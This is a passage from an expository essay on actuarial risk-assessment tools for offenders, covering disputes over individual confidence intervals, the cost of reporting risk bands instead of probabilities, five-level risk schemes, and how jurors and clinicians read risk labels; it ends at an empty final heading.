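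Their third and most fundamental reason is that Wilson's formula uses data from a group to estimate that group's rate, and changing n cannot turn it into an estimate of something else. Mossman makes a similar point about the critics' card game. A player who calculates an interval of 12% to 99% for one deal ignores everything known about a 52-card deck and treats the card drawn as one-quarter diamond, although a single card either is a diamond or is not.

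Cooke and Michie's later formula fails because a yes-or-no outcome has no separate σ to estimate. The probability alone determines the spread, √[p(1 − p)], which is 0.48 for Daniel's 35%. Linear regression also gives everybody with the same score the same average, so even a valid interval of this kind would describe the scatter of outcomes, not differences in underlying risk between Daniel and Peter.

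Hanson and Howard (2010), whom Imrey and Dawid list among the earlier objectors, asked what an interval for a yes-or-no outcome would look like. The only possible results are 0 and 1, so a range that has to cover 95% of them must include both whenever the probability lies between 5% and 95%. A tool that could split offenders into one group with a 94% risk and another with a 6% risk would be far better than anything in use, yet the interval for every person in both groups would run from 0 to 1. A clinician's "low risk" would have the same interval unless it meant a risk below 5%. The interval is this wide because the outcome is yes-or-no, so its width doesn't measure how good the tool is.

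Hart and Cooke's study of 90 sex offenders used a legitimate formula, but the formula gives intervals for the average risk of men with a particular set of scores. Hart and Cooke took these intervals as limits on what anyone could know about one man. Imrey and Dawid invite readers to add a short instruction to Hart and Cooke's published code so that it counts each man ten times, then a hundred. Ten times the data narrows such intervals by a factor of about three.

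Data with one outcome per person can't by themselves reveal Daniel's own risk, as distinct from that of men like him. The two imaginary populations described earlier, one in which everybody has a 60% risk and one in which 60% are certain to reoffend and 40% never will, produce identical data of this kind. An interval for individual risk would have to differ between the two populations, but identical data can only give identical intervals. Imrey and Dawid conclude that such an interval is impossible, not just wide, without repeated outcomes from the man himself or an assumption about how risk varies within his band.

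Some researchers have collected roughly the right kind of data. Every week, they interviewed 132 mentally ill people at high risk of frequent violence, along with others who knew them, and recorded events day by day where they could. A parole board can't collect such data on a prisoner it hasn't yet released.

The psychologist Gordon Allport raised the underlying objection in 1942. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reproduces the passage, in which Allport wrote that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. In Allport's view, that delinquent is certain either to reoffend or to go straight, and someone who knew all the causes could say which. Allport was describing the second imaginary population. He may have been right about delinquents, but a parole board that does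 not know the causes would face the same outcomes whether or not he was, and 80% would be just as good a forecast. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered a similar objection in medicine, arguing that if every patient is unique, doctors can't learn from their past patients either.

The critics said in 2007 that if the individual margins were not huge, they were unknown. Both sides accept this narrower claim but disagree about whether a decision maker needs to know the margin.

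### Deciding without the margin

Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, argued that the purpose of risk assessment is to make choices, and that a sound probability helps with a choice even when nobody can tell how it will turn out. Daniel's estimate is 35%, and the critics' interval for his band is 27% to 44%. A board that detains at 50% can release him with some confidence, because the whole interval lies below its threshold. A board that detains at 25% can be equally confident in detaining him. If a board detains at 40%, the band's true rate might be above its threshold even though the estimate is below it. Mossman and Sellke say that this board should still go by the best estimate and release him.

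They also argued that unspecified differences between people in a band should not affect a rational decision. Let V be the harm of a new violent offence and D the harm of a needless detention. Releasing a man whose risk is p causes an expected harm of pV, and detaining him causes an expected harm of (1 − p)D. Suppose the board thinks Daniel is equally likely to have a 10% risk or a 60% risk. The expected harm of releasing him is 0.05V + 0.30V = 0.35V, the same as if the board were sure his risk was 35%. The expected harm of detaining him is 0.65D in both cases, so the decision depends only on his average risk.

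This answers the critics as long as the board has nothing else to go on. Mossman and Sellke assumed as much when they asked what individual risk could mean if all one knows about a person is the risk group. In practice, an assessor has met the man and read his file. If one telephone call could reveal whether Daniel's risk was 10% or 60%, it would be well worth making because the risks within the band vary so widely. Peter's stroke is a difference that somebody can specify, and Imrey and Dawid do not expect many people to insist that an assessor ignore a physical incapacity of that kind. They say that whether clinicians' adjustments improve forecasts in general is a question for experiments.

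Mossman later turned the argument into a story about two sisters who inherit nine jars of pennies from their aunt. Their cousin repeatedly draws a penny, tells them which jar it came from, and puts it back. The sisters bet on each draw using a ticket that pays $1 if the penny was made at the Denver mint. One sister names a price for the ticket, and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. Naming any price other than her honest estimate of the probability would give the other sister an advantage. After 618 draws, the counts for the nine jars match the nine rows of the VRAG table.

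Mary looks at each jar separately. She has seen no Denver pennies in 11 draws from the first jar, but doesn't conclude that it has none. Her method in effect adds half a Denver penny and half a non-Denver penny to each count, which gives 0.5 out of 12, or about 4%. For the fourth jar, with 19 Denver pennies in 111 draws, she sets a price of 17 cents. Kathy has heard that Denver pennies became rarer over the years, so she fits a curve through all nine jars, much as Imrey and Dawid did with the bands. She is 95% sure that the fourth jar's share is between 16% and 24%, and would gladly buy Mary's ticket.

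Each penny is unique, and its exact position in the jar affects whether Steve picks it. The sisters don't know the position, so it can't affect their price. When a friend objects that they can't give a confidence interval for the next penny, Mary replies that they are setting prices, not trying to predict a probability or anything else.

The sisters' method is Bayesian, meaning they start with a belief about each jar and revise it as results come in. Scurich and John (2012) also took a Bayesian approach to the dispute over groups and individuals. The approach is attractive to a court because it gives the probability that a rate lies in some range, which a confidence interval strictly does not. Applied to Daniel's band, Mary's method gives an estimate of 35% and about a 15% chance that the band's true rate is above 40%. A board with a threshold of 40% could use that, but it describes only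 the band, and Bayesian arithmetic alone isn't enough to work out how far Daniel differs from the other men in it.

The story also leaves out much of what makes the real problem hard. In it, Steve never misreads the label on a jar, and the next penny certainly comes from the same jar as the earlier ones. A real assessor can put a man in the wrong band, and a prisoner assessed today may come from a different country or decade than the people used to calculate the tool's published rates. Mossman concedes that it is questionable whether those rates are as relevant to a new person as the earlier draws are to the next penny. He also agrees with readers who dislike locking people up on the principles of rational betting, but says their objection is moral or legal and has nothing to do with the width of an interval.

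### From averages to one defendant

Defenders therefore base their case for the tools on average outcomes. Imrey and Dawid argue that if courts can distinguish high-risk groups from low-risk ones and act on the difference, there will be less violence and fewer needless detentions, even though nobody will be able to say which individuals benefited. Harris, Rice and Quinsey argue more combatively that avoiding the tools leads to less accurate decisions, which together result in avoidable victims, unnecessary confinement or both.

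Hart, Michie and Cooke replied beneath the letter. They said that in the research their opponents relied on, statistical methods had beaten clinical judgment in only about 45% of studies, and clinicians had done equally well or better in the rest. They advised against "betting big on the toss of a single coin". The figure is less damaging than they made it sound, because clinicians rarely did better. Recht cites a review of 136 comparisons, published in 2000, in which statistical methods were clearly better in 46%, the two were about equal in 48%, and clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. Someone who had to choose one method without knowing which kind of case they faced would still choose the statistical one.

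Recht gives a reason to be less impressed by that record. If predictions are judged by their average success, the best possible rule is to group people by the recorded data and predict from each group's past rate. Statistical methods therefore win almost by definition, given the same data and a future that resembles the past. This supports the defenders on accuracy but leaves open whether average accuracy is the right standard for a court. Imrey and Dawid themselves say that democratic societies often put other values first.

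In *Challenges to court room mental health decision-making in the face of uncertainty*, the psychiatrists Duggan and Sarkar (2026) discuss the position of the expert witness. They accept that actuarial tools predict violence better than clinical opinion does, but they are concerned about applying group evidence to one defendant. They borrow a distinction between framework evidence, such as how common violence is among people with schizophrenia, and diagnostic evidence, which applies such findings to the person on trial. Legal scholars and statisticians had described diagnostic opinions as little more than educated guesses.

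Duggan and Sarkar conclude that experts can offer more than that, because long clinical training gives them tacit knowledge, or skill they use but cannot fully explain. They would strengthen this knowledge with criteria adapted from Hill's work on the causes of disease, such as whether the mental disorder came before the offence and whether the expert has ruled out other explanations. They also favour Bayesian reasoning, but think it needs more work before it can become standard in court, because experts must choose a starting belief, the data are often weak, and the calculations are hard to explain.

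Their paper is a conceptual analysis and does not test whether tacit knowledge makes forecasts more accurate. The adapted criteria are also designed to explain a past offence, so they offer little help with Daniel, whose parole board wants to know about the future. Duggan and Sarkar do report one proposal relevant to that decision, from the psychologist Elwood, who has suggested that a court should keep a sex offender in civil commitment only if his risk exceeds the legal threshold by a credible margin of error. Mossman and Sellke would act on the best estimate alone. With a threshold of 50% and the critics' intervals for the VRAG bands, both rules would confine the men in bands 8 and 9. Only Mossman and Sellke's rule would also confine the 74 men in band 7, whose rate is 55% with an interval of 44% to 66%.

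## The case for reporting a probability instead of a band

Some researchers accept the tools' probabilities but object to the bands. They would have an assessor tell the parole board "35%" instead of "medium". Imrey and Dawid note that a forecast can come from a statistical model instead of one row of a table, and a model can give every score its own value.

Suppose risk rises as steadily within the VRAG's bands as it does between them on Imrey and Dawid's fitted curve. The forecasts in band 5 then run from about 26% for a man who scores 0 to 37% for a man who scores 6, and Daniel, with a score of 5, gets 35%. A man who scores 7 gets 39%, so one disputed point at the cut-off changes the forecast by about two percentage points instead of nine. The three assessors who scored Daniel −1, 5 and 7 would give him 24%, 35% and 39%, instead of the 17%, 35% and 44% they get from the bands. Their forecasts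 would still differ, but by up to 15 percentage points instead of 27, because the cut-offs would no longer exaggerate the disagreement.

### What a band costs

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and no event as 0. Lower scores are better. Let q be a person's calibrated probability, so that a share q of all the people with that probability have the outcome. If an assessor reports f instead, the expected squared error is:

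q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The term q(1 − q) comes from the uncertainty of the outcome and doesn't depend on what the assessor reports. The term (f − q)² is the penalty for reporting something other than q. If the assessor gives everyone in a band the band's mean probability, m, the average of (m − q)² is the variance of q within the band, so the expected Brier score rises by that amount. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) prove a more general version that also covers other ways of scoring forecasts.

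If the probabilities of a band's members are spread evenly from 10% to 30%, their mean is 20% and their variance is the width squared divided by 12, or 0.04 ÷ 12 = 0.0033. The expected Brier score is 0.1567 when each person gets their own probability. Giving everyone 20% instead raises the score by the variance, to 0.16, which is only about 2% worse.

Suppose an agency acts on anyone with a forecast of 25% or more. If it uses the band's figure of 20% for every member, it acts on nobody, although a quarter of the members have a probability above 25%. An agency with a threshold of 15% would act on everybody, including the quarter whose probability is below 15%.

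The average loss is small because the Brier score squares the distance between the two forecasts. Nobody in this band is more than ten percentage points from the mean, and even a ten-point gap adds only 0.01. Distance doesn't matter when a threshold is applied. People whose probabilities are 26% and 30% are both on the other side of it from the band's 20%.

The changed decisions are also close calls, so each matters little on average. A threshold of 25% fits an agency that considers one event as bad as three needless interventions. If the band has 1,000 members and intervening always works, acting on the 250 people above 25% prevents about 69 events and leads to about 181 needless interventions. Measured in needless interventions, this reduces total harm by 25, or about 4%, from the 600 that would result if the agency did nothing. The agency may consider that reduction small, but it comes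 from changing the decision for 250 people.

Merging the VRAG table's nine bands into the three on the State of Tennessee form lowers the AUC from .76 to .72 and raises the Brier score from 0.171 to 0.181. Forecasting the base rate of 31% for everyone would score 0.214, so the nine bands improve on it by 0.043, and merging them loses nearly a quarter of that improvement. These figures slightly overstate how well the nine bands perform, because the same men supplied both the rates and the outcomes. A board that releases men whose risk is below 40%, and sees only "Medium", at 32%, would release all 323 men in that band, including the 96 men in band 6, of whom 44% were violent again.

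Grouping probabilities has also caused problems in weather forecasting. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, examined 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The original forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, against 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Grouping them into only a few bins made the score up to 25% worse, and variation within the bins still mattered with five bins.

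### Whether the finer numbers mean anything

The derivation assumes that the finer probabilities are calibrated, which is hard to achieve with little data. Band 5 of the VRAG has 116 men spread over seven scores, or about 17 men per score. If six of 17 were violent again, the 95% interval for that score would run from 17% to 59%. The raw rates for individual scores would therefore be mostly noise. Stephenson and colleagues describe binning as a crude form of smoothing, which makes the estimated rates steadier but can bias them. A fitted curve smooths the rates without jumps at the cut-offs, but it can also be wrong, as Imrey and Dawid's curve was when it missed the reversal among the lowest Static-99 scores.

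In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether fine distinctions between probabilities carry information in world politics, where many analysts think that exact probabilities are false precision. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. When the researchers grouped the finished forecasts into seven, three or two bins, to match the vocabularies that intelligence analysts use, the forecasts consistently became less accurate. A tool that puts its probabilities into bands does nearly the same thing. But the result comes from human judgments about politics, so we can't infer from it how many grades of risk a tool built on 618 men can support.

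### Grouping the predictors and grouping the forecast

Statisticians have warned against grouping for decades, though they have mostly had something else in mind, which is cutting up the predictors that go into a model. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, worked out the cost for two normally distributed variables with a correlation of r. Splitting one of them into "high" and "low" multiplies the correlation by:

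h ÷ √[ p(1 − p) ]

Here p is the share of people on one side of the cut, and h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. For a split at the mean, p is .5 and h is .399, so the correlation falls to .798r. The split variable explains 64% as much of the variance as the original did. Splitting one standard deviation from the mean, which researchers often do to isolate "clear-cut" cases, lowers this to 44%. In Cohen's example, a study of 80 people has a 78% chance of detecting a true correlation of .30. Splitting one variable at the mean lowers the chance to 57%, the same as in a study of 50 people that kept the variable whole.

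Grouping adds a new error to those already in a measurement. Cohen therefore called it a misconception to defend grouping, as some researchers do, on the grounds that a rough measurement deserves only rough categories. Grouping also adds error when a tool's assessors often disagree, and broad bands don't make their scores any more reliable.

Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, showed the effect of cut-offs in 207 patients with a chronic liver disease, of whom 105 died. They built one survival model that split age and bilirubin (a pigment in the blood) at the median and another that kept both continuous. The continuous model explained 31% more of the variation in survival. A third model used the "optimal" cut-offs, which separated these patients best, and explained only 6% more than the median split. Searching the data for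 such cut-offs raises the chance of a false finding from the nominal 5% to between 25% and 50%.

In a much larger study, *Quantifying the impact of different approaches for handling continuous predictors*, Collins, Ogundimu and colleagues (2016) built models to predict hip fracture from the records of English general practices and tested them on 61,563 women in Scotland. They measured discrimination with the c-index, a version of the AUC for outcomes that occur over time. The results below are for models built on samples with 2,000 fractures.

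| How the model treated age and body mass index | c-index in Scotland |
|---|---|
| Two groups, split at the median | .79 |
| Three equal groups | .84 |
| Four equal groups | .86 |
| Five equal groups | .88 |
| Continuous | .89 |

Banding loses the most information when there are very few groups. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, write that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups. By Cohen's arithmetic, five equal groups keep about 90% of the variance of a normally distributed variable.

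These percentages don't carry over directly to a tool's bands. If a developer splits age at 50 before building a model, the model treats people aged 51 and 80 as the same age. Splitting other predictors can lose information in the same way. If the developer groups only the finished forecasts, the model has already used all the detail. The loss is then the variance within the bands, and the exact probability is still on file.

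Royston and colleagues advise researchers to keep the predictors continuous and apply cut-offs only to the final score, since doctors need groups when they choose treatments. They divided their own liver patients into four risk groups, whose chances of surviving three years ranged from about 25% to about 90%. Their paper therefore gives good support for changing how developers score the items, but little for abolishing risk bands.

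### Deciding what counts as "high"

Scurich (2018), in *The case against categorical risk estimates*, wants forensic assessors to stop reporting categories. Judges and practitioners prefer them, and two of the most common instruments, the HCR-20 and the Static-99, require them. Scurich's first objection is that there is no agreement on how much risk makes a person "high risk". The student in Glasgow was rated "high risk" because of a 26% chance of sexual reoffending within five years, while the men in the "Medium" band on the Tennessee form had a 32% rate of new violence over a longer period. Different outcomes and periods may justify different cut-offs, but a court that hears only "high" or "medium" doesn't learn which outcome or period the label refers to.

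Vague words have misled decision-makers in other fields. Friedman and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30% but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were favourable.

Scurich also cites studies in which putting a continuous estimate into categories did not improve prediction. This is unsurprising, because anyone who knows the score can work out the category. The finding is mainly evidence against the belief that the cut-offs mark real boundaries between kinds of offender.

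The other objection is that whoever decides where "high" begins is also deciding how many needless detentions are worth one prevented offence. Scurich argues that this is a value judgment, which science can't settle, and that an expert who makes it is doing the jury's job. The profession has already denounced expert testimony that a person is or is not "dangerous". In Scurich's view, "high risk" is the same sort of statement with more categories.

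This objection is strongest when a label triggers a recommendation, as on the Vermont form, where the "high" range generally carried a recommendation of prison for sex offenders. A judge who follows that recommendation adopts a trade-off that the form's developers chose. The objection is weaker against a report that puts Daniel in the fifth of nine bands and gives the band's rate, because a cut-off that triggers no recommendation implies nothing about whether to detain him. Assessors also can't always leave out the category; Congress, for example, has told the federal prison system to use four. Reporting a probability returns the value judgment to the court or the legislature, which still has to make it.

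### Older prisoners in Quebec

Arbour, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Traditional Risk Scores*, tested in detail what scores and bands discard. They had all 45,535 Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI) assessments that Quebec's provincial prisons carried out between 2008 and 2015. The LS/CMI belongs to the same family as the LSI-R used on Lord Watson. In these prisons, probation officers assess people sentenced to at least six months, and use the results to predict reoffending and steer people towards rehabilitation programmes (Arbour, Lacroix and Marchand, 2021, *Prison Rehabilitation Programs*). The score can also affect parole.

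The LS/CMI has 43 items worth one point each. The bands are very low (0 to 4), low (5 to 10), medium (11 to 19), high (20 to 29) and very high (30 to 43). In slides for a talk, also called *Beyond Traditional Risk Scores*, Arbour, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues (2024) listed the information lost when an assessment is reduced to a band. Every item counts equally, however well it predicts reoffending. The officer rates many items on a scale such as 0 to 3, but the scoring rules reduce the rating to 0 or 1. A prisoner with disciplinary sanctions gets one point whether there was one sanction or ten. The file records the prisoner's age, but the score doesn't include it.

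To find out how much this matters, the researchers used a random forest. A decision tree splits the sample on the answer that best separates people who were convicted again from people who were not, then splits each part in the same way. A random forest averages many such trees, so it can give some items more weight than others and let the importance of one answer depend on another. The researchers built the forest on some of the assessments and tested it on others. They then compared the forest's estimate of each person's probability of reoffending within two years with the probability implied by that person's score or band.

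The bands overstated the risk of older people by about ten percentage points. If a band's overall rate were 50%, an older man in it would have a risk of about 40%. This lends some support to Cooke's objection in the case of Lord Watson, who was about twice as old as the average prisoner in the sample behind the LSI-R.

Arbour and colleagues call this misclassification, even though the probation officers may have scored every form correctly. The difference is between people in the same band, and anyone with the file could have predicted it. A band can be well calibrated and still contain such differences.

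In the Quebec study, an "error" means a disagreement with another model, a random forest. Arbour and colleagues write that the forest accurately predicts individual probabilities. Taken literally, that claim can't be established from one outcome per person, for the reasons Imrey and Dawid gave. The result for older people is safer because it concerns a group and can be tested against that group's reconvictions.

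How much of the ten points is the fault of the bands? The result that Perez-Lebel and colleagues proved also helps here, because it divides the loss within a band into two parts:

variance within the band = variance between the average risks at each score + average variance among people with the same score

Reporting a probability for each exact score instead of a band accounts for differences in risk between scores in the same band, but not between people with the same score. A man of 25 and a man of 60 who both score 24 would still get the same forecast.

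Banding could contribute to the age error only if older people tend to have the lower scores within their bands. Suppose the reconviction rate rises by two percentage points with each point of the score. That is steep, since it would mean a difference of 86 percentage points between the lowest and highest scores. If older people in the "high" band score one point less than the band's average, banding accounts for two of the ten percentage points of error. The lowest score in the band, 20, is about four and a half points below the middle, which comes to nine percentage points. Banding could therefore explain nearly all of the error in that band only if almost every older person in it were at the bottom, so most of the error probably comes from the score itself.

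Arbour and colleagues tested simpler fixes. They predicted reoffending from the exact score, then from a score that weighted the items by importance, and then from the weighted score and age. These adjustments removed only some of the errors. The forest also had access to details that the scoring rules discard, and it could combine answers in ways that a sum of points can't. The published paper attributes the errors to the equal weights, the discarded detail and the omission of age. The slides also mention the breadth of the bands.

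For older prisoners, then, replacing "high" with the rate for their exact score would mostly repeat the same mistake more precisely, because a probability is only as accurate as the score it is based on.

The researchers' own remedy keeps the bands. They sorted the forest's probabilities into five new groups with k-means, an algorithm that tries to minimize the total squared distance between members and their group's average. For probabilities, this means trying to find the bands that worsen the Brier score least. The new bands avoid the overstatement for older people. They also follow the advice of Royston and colleagues, because the cut-offs are applied only after the model has used all the detail. But an officer can no longer find someone's band by adding up points. Arbour and colleagues kept categories because they thought individual probabilities might be inconvenient in practice.

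## The case for keeping bands

A parole board has to either release a prisoner or hold him, and a prison with three treatment programmes has to assign him to one of them or none. Anyone who turns a probability into such a decision has to set a cut-off, and people on the same side of it get the same treatment. An agency that acts when the estimated risk is 25% or more has two bands in effect, even if its reports give exact probabilities.

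When a tool's cut-off lies exactly at the agency's threshold, the band and the probability lead to the same decision for everyone. The 10% to 30% band in the earlier example caused problems only because the agency's threshold fell inside it. Defenders of bands can therefore accept the arithmetic and move the cut-off. Public Safety Canada's *Static-99R Coding Rules* (2016), the manual for a revision of the Static-99 that weights age differently, allows a jurisdiction that wants to send the riskiest 10% of men to an intensive programme to define a band for them. Because scores are whole numbers, the band can only approximate that 10%. In the percentiles given by Helmus, Lee and colleagues (2021) in *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook*, 7.6% of men score 6 or more and 15% score 5 or more.

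One set of cut-offs can't suit every decision. A probation office may reasonably add a monthly visit at a much lower risk than a court would require for indefinite detention.

Bands can also make decisions more consistent. In *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* (2003), Monahan and Silver asked 26 judges how likely violence would have to be before they ordered short-term hospital commitment for danger to others. The judges chose from five risk classes taken from the MacArthur study of psychiatric patients. As a group they chose the class with a 26% likelihood of violence, but individual judges differed greatly. If all 26 read the same report giving a probability of 26%, the person's freedom would depend partly on which judge had the case. A published rule that attaches an action to each band removes that dependence, and the person can check whether the court followed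 it. But a legislature could write the same rule as a probability, so this is more an argument for setting the threshold in advance than for leaving the probability out of the report.

Another worry about individual forecasts is false precision. Helmus and colleagues estimate that men who score 10 on the Static-99R have a 48.7% chance of sexual reoffending within five years, with a 95% interval of 42.0% to 55.4%. The figures come from a curve fitted to data on 7,244 men, 483 of whom reoffended. In the Canadian samples behind the tool's percentiles, only 0.02% of men scored 10 or more. At that rate, one or two of the 7,244 would have scored that high, so the 48.7% is based almost entirely on men with lower scores. A band for everyone who scores 6 or more would contain about 550 men. According to Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, evaluators who avoid numbers often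 do so because they think research doesn't support such specific figures. Rounding the forecast to "about half" would also avoid false precision, without using a band.

A relative risk level may also apply across samples more consistently than a rate. Palo Alto University's *Can evaluators be confident in the relative risk differences* describes a study in which base rates differed significantly between Static-99R samples, but relative risks varied no more than expected by chance.

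Judges and practitioners prefer categories, as even Scurich concedes. That preference matters if they would misuse a number instead, and Garrett and Monahan (2020) write that decision makers often fail to use quantitative risk information consistently. But people can prefer a format that leads them to worse decisions.

### Two attempts to fix what a level means

Labels are of little use if every tool's developers define them differently. *A Five-Level Risk and Needs System* (Hanson, Bourgon and colleagues, 2017), published by the Justice Center of the US Council of State Governments, proposed a common scheme. Each level combines an expected rate of reoffending with a description of the person's "criminogenic needs", or problems linked to offending, such as pro-criminal attitudes. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* (Hogan and Olver, 2021) summarizes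 the levels as follows.

| Level | Expected reoffending within two years | Typical person |
|---|---|---|
| I | Under 5% | Generally law-abiding in outlook, with a risk close to the general population's |
| II | 5% to 30% | One or two needs |
| III | 30% to 49% | Several needs; the average case |
| IV | 50% to 84% | Many severe needs |
| V | 85% or more | Most of the major needs, long-standing |

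The scheme also attaches a response to each level, whereas a probability of 90% on its own comes with no instructions. The State of Minnesota's *Supervision Standards Table* (2026) tells officers to monitor people at Level V once a week and to provide long-term, intensive programmes.

The Static-99R was the first existing tool to adopt the scheme. Hanson, Babchishin and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating the Results of Criterion Referenced Prediction Measures*, had to adapt it because sexual reoffending is much rarer than reoffending in general. They first defined Level III, which centres on the median score and includes about half of the men. Level I is for men whose five-year risk of a new sexual offence is 2% or less, no higher than the risk of a first sexual offence among people with only non-sexual records. Level II covers the scores between Levels I and III. No score corresponded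 to virtually certain reoffending, so they left out Level V and split Level IV in two. Men in Level IVa reoffend at about twice the average rate, and those in Level IVb at three to four times the average.

The table gives Helmus and colleagues' figures for routine samples, meaning men not selected for high risk or for treatment. The last column compares each level with men who score 2, the median.

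| Level | Label | Scores | Share of men | Five-year rate | Projected 20-year rate | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Very low | −3, −2 | 6% | 0.7–1.1% | 1.5–2.2% | 0.2–0.3 |
| II | Below average | −1, 0 | 18% | 1.6–2.2% | 3.1–4.5% | 0.4–0.5 |
| III | Average | 1 to 3 | 50% | 3.2–6.5% | 6.3–12.5% | 0.7–1.4 |
| IVa | Above average | 4, 5 | 18% | 9.2–12.8% | 17.2–23.4% | 1.9–2.7 |
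| IVb | Well above average | 6 or more | 8% | 17.6–48.7% | 31.2–60.9% | 3.8–7.3 |

These levels have a stated rationale, which many older ones lacked. Public Safety Canada's manual describes the usual methods of turning scores into levels as poorly defined and hard to compare. But the boundaries are less firm than the definitions suggest. Men who score −1 are placed in Level II, although their five-year rate of 1.6% meets the 2% standard for Level I. Level IVb is so broad that a man with an 18% risk gets the same label as one with a 49% risk.

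The shared level names also mean different things in different schemes. In the general scheme, Level III means that 30% to 49% of people will reoffend within two years. On the Static-99R, it means that 3% to 7% of men will commit a new sexual offence within five years. The two levels are alike only in covering the middle of a population, so a judge who learned the term from a general tool could badly overestimate a sex offender's risk. The Violence Risk Scale–Sexual Offense Version (VRS-SO) uses the same level names but defines them by rank, so Level I is the lowest 5% of scores. When Hogan and Olver compared the Static-99R and VRS-SO on 1,404 men, the levels matched in just over a third of cases.

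Hogan and Olver also checked the descriptions of needs. Men at the same Static-99R level varied widely in how many needs they had, and their profiles differed from those expected under the scheme. This isn't surprising, because the tool's ten items cover age, relationship history, criminal record and victims, but not most needs. Yet the optional wording for court reports in Helmus and colleagues' workbook says that men at Level IVa often have many needs, most of them chronic and severe. An evaluator who uses that wording after scoring only the Static-99R is describing the man's needs when nobody has assessed them.

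Redrawing the levels can also change what happens to people whose scores stay the same. Hogan and Olver describe researchers who applied the five levels to assessments at an outpatient programme for sexual offending. Probation officers used these assessments to decide on compulsory treatment and extra restrictions. With the same scores, 45% of the people moved from the lowest of five categories to Level III.

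### Jurors and clinicians

In *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, Krauss and colleagues (2018) asked mock jurors whether to commit a man as a "sexually violent predator" after his prison term. The jurors heard testimony based on the Static-99R that put him at one of four levels of risk, expressed either in words or as a probability. Higher risk led to more votes for commitment among jurors who heard words, but not among those who heard numbers.

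This is good evidence for labels, since a risk assessment that has no effect on the verdict is pointless. But the jurors overestimated reoffending in general, most of all when an expert described a higher risk in words. Labels helped them tell high risk from low but moved their estimates further from the true rate. If jurors already commit too many men, a label that makes them more willing to commit high-risk men corrects only part of the problem and may add to it. The jurors also reduced the four levels to two, "low" and "high", so the finer distinctions made little difference to them.

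Varela and colleagues (2014) studied 211 people called for jury duty by an urban court. Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* reports that participants saw a significant difference between a high-scoring and a low-scoring offender when the results came as categories. The university's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* adds that they ignored or misunderstood risk ratios, especially ratios that indicated low risk. But 95% of them thought the offender would commit a new sexual offence within five years, which left so little disagreement that the researchers didn't compare the formats on this question. The highest five-year rate for any Static-99R score in the routine samples is 49%. Changing the format will not do much for jurors who start with a belief like that.

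Clinicians may cope better with numbers. In *Communicating Violence Risk Information to Forensic Decisionmakers*, Hilton, Harris and colleagues (2005) gave 60 experienced forensic clinicians the case histories of a higher-risk and a lower-risk patient and asked how much security each needed. The clinicians distinguished best between the two patients when they also had a statement of the probability of violence. Without one, they tended to be cautious, and some declined to decide. The researchers report a comparison between having a probability statement and having none, so the result doesn't show that a number works better than a label.

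Slovic and Monahan found in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* that the response scale people were given strongly affected their judgments of the probability of harm, including when those people were forensic clinicians. Replacing a clinician's unaided "medium" with an unaided "30%" may therefore gain very little. Actuarial rates don't have this weakness, because they come from counting outcomes.

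### What "high risk" means to people

The judges in Monahan and Silver's survey said when they would act, but a judge might commit someone at 26% and still describe that risk as moderate. In *Classification of Risk in Psychiatry*, Gale, Hawley and Sivakumaran (2011) asked directly about the labels. They told 252 mental health professionals who regularly assessed risk to imagine a computer program that could predict very accurately what a patient would do in the next year. Each professional saw 12 probabilities, from 0.0003% to 20%, and labelled each one "high", "medium" or "low". The outcome was a fatal assault for a quarter of the group, and serious self-harm, losing a job, or brief nausea from medication for the others.

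For a fatal assault, the median professional called any probability of 0.9% or more "high". Individual thresholds ranged from 0.005% to 20%, a 4,000-fold difference. The median threshold for serious self-harm was 4%. The researchers had expected lower thresholds for worse outcomes, but only the fatal assault stood out, and professionals treated serious self-harm much like nausea. The list of probabilities stopped at 20%, which probably encouraged people to call that figure high. They might have set different thresholds in real assessments.

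Those results come from the 52% of professionals who labelled the figures in a consistent order. The rest gave a smaller probability a higher label at least once. Even among the consistent group, about one in four gave different labels to 1% and 0.9%.

The study shows that "high risk" conveys very little when nobody has defined it, and it is usually used as evidence against labels. But it also supports keeping bands, because a published cut-off decides for every reader whether a probability is high enough to worry about. If a report contains only a probability, each reader has to make that decision alone, and nearly half of the professionals in the study couldn't do so in a consistent order.

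The label "high risk" corresponds to different rates of violence on different tools. Across 57 samples assessed with eight common instruments, people in the Static-99's "high risk" group were violent at an average rate of 7% a year. The figure was 22% for the VRAG and 41% for the HCR-20, where clinicians choose the label themselves. Half the samples had yearly rates below 6.5% or above 19%. Some of this spread reflects differences in the people, the length of follow-up and what counted as violence, but a reader who sees only the label doesn't know about those differences either.

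Adding more words for probability doesn't necessarily convey more levels of it. An influential US Department of Defense table for rating hazards has five such words. *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns* reports that when people placed such terms on a 100-point line, "frequent" averaged 72, "probable" 68, "occasionally" 40, "remote" 20 and "improbable" 18, so the five words conveyed about three levels. Ratings of the same word can also vary between surveys. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* reports that "somewhat likely" had a median of 60 in one survey and 40 in the next.

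### Giving the label and the number together

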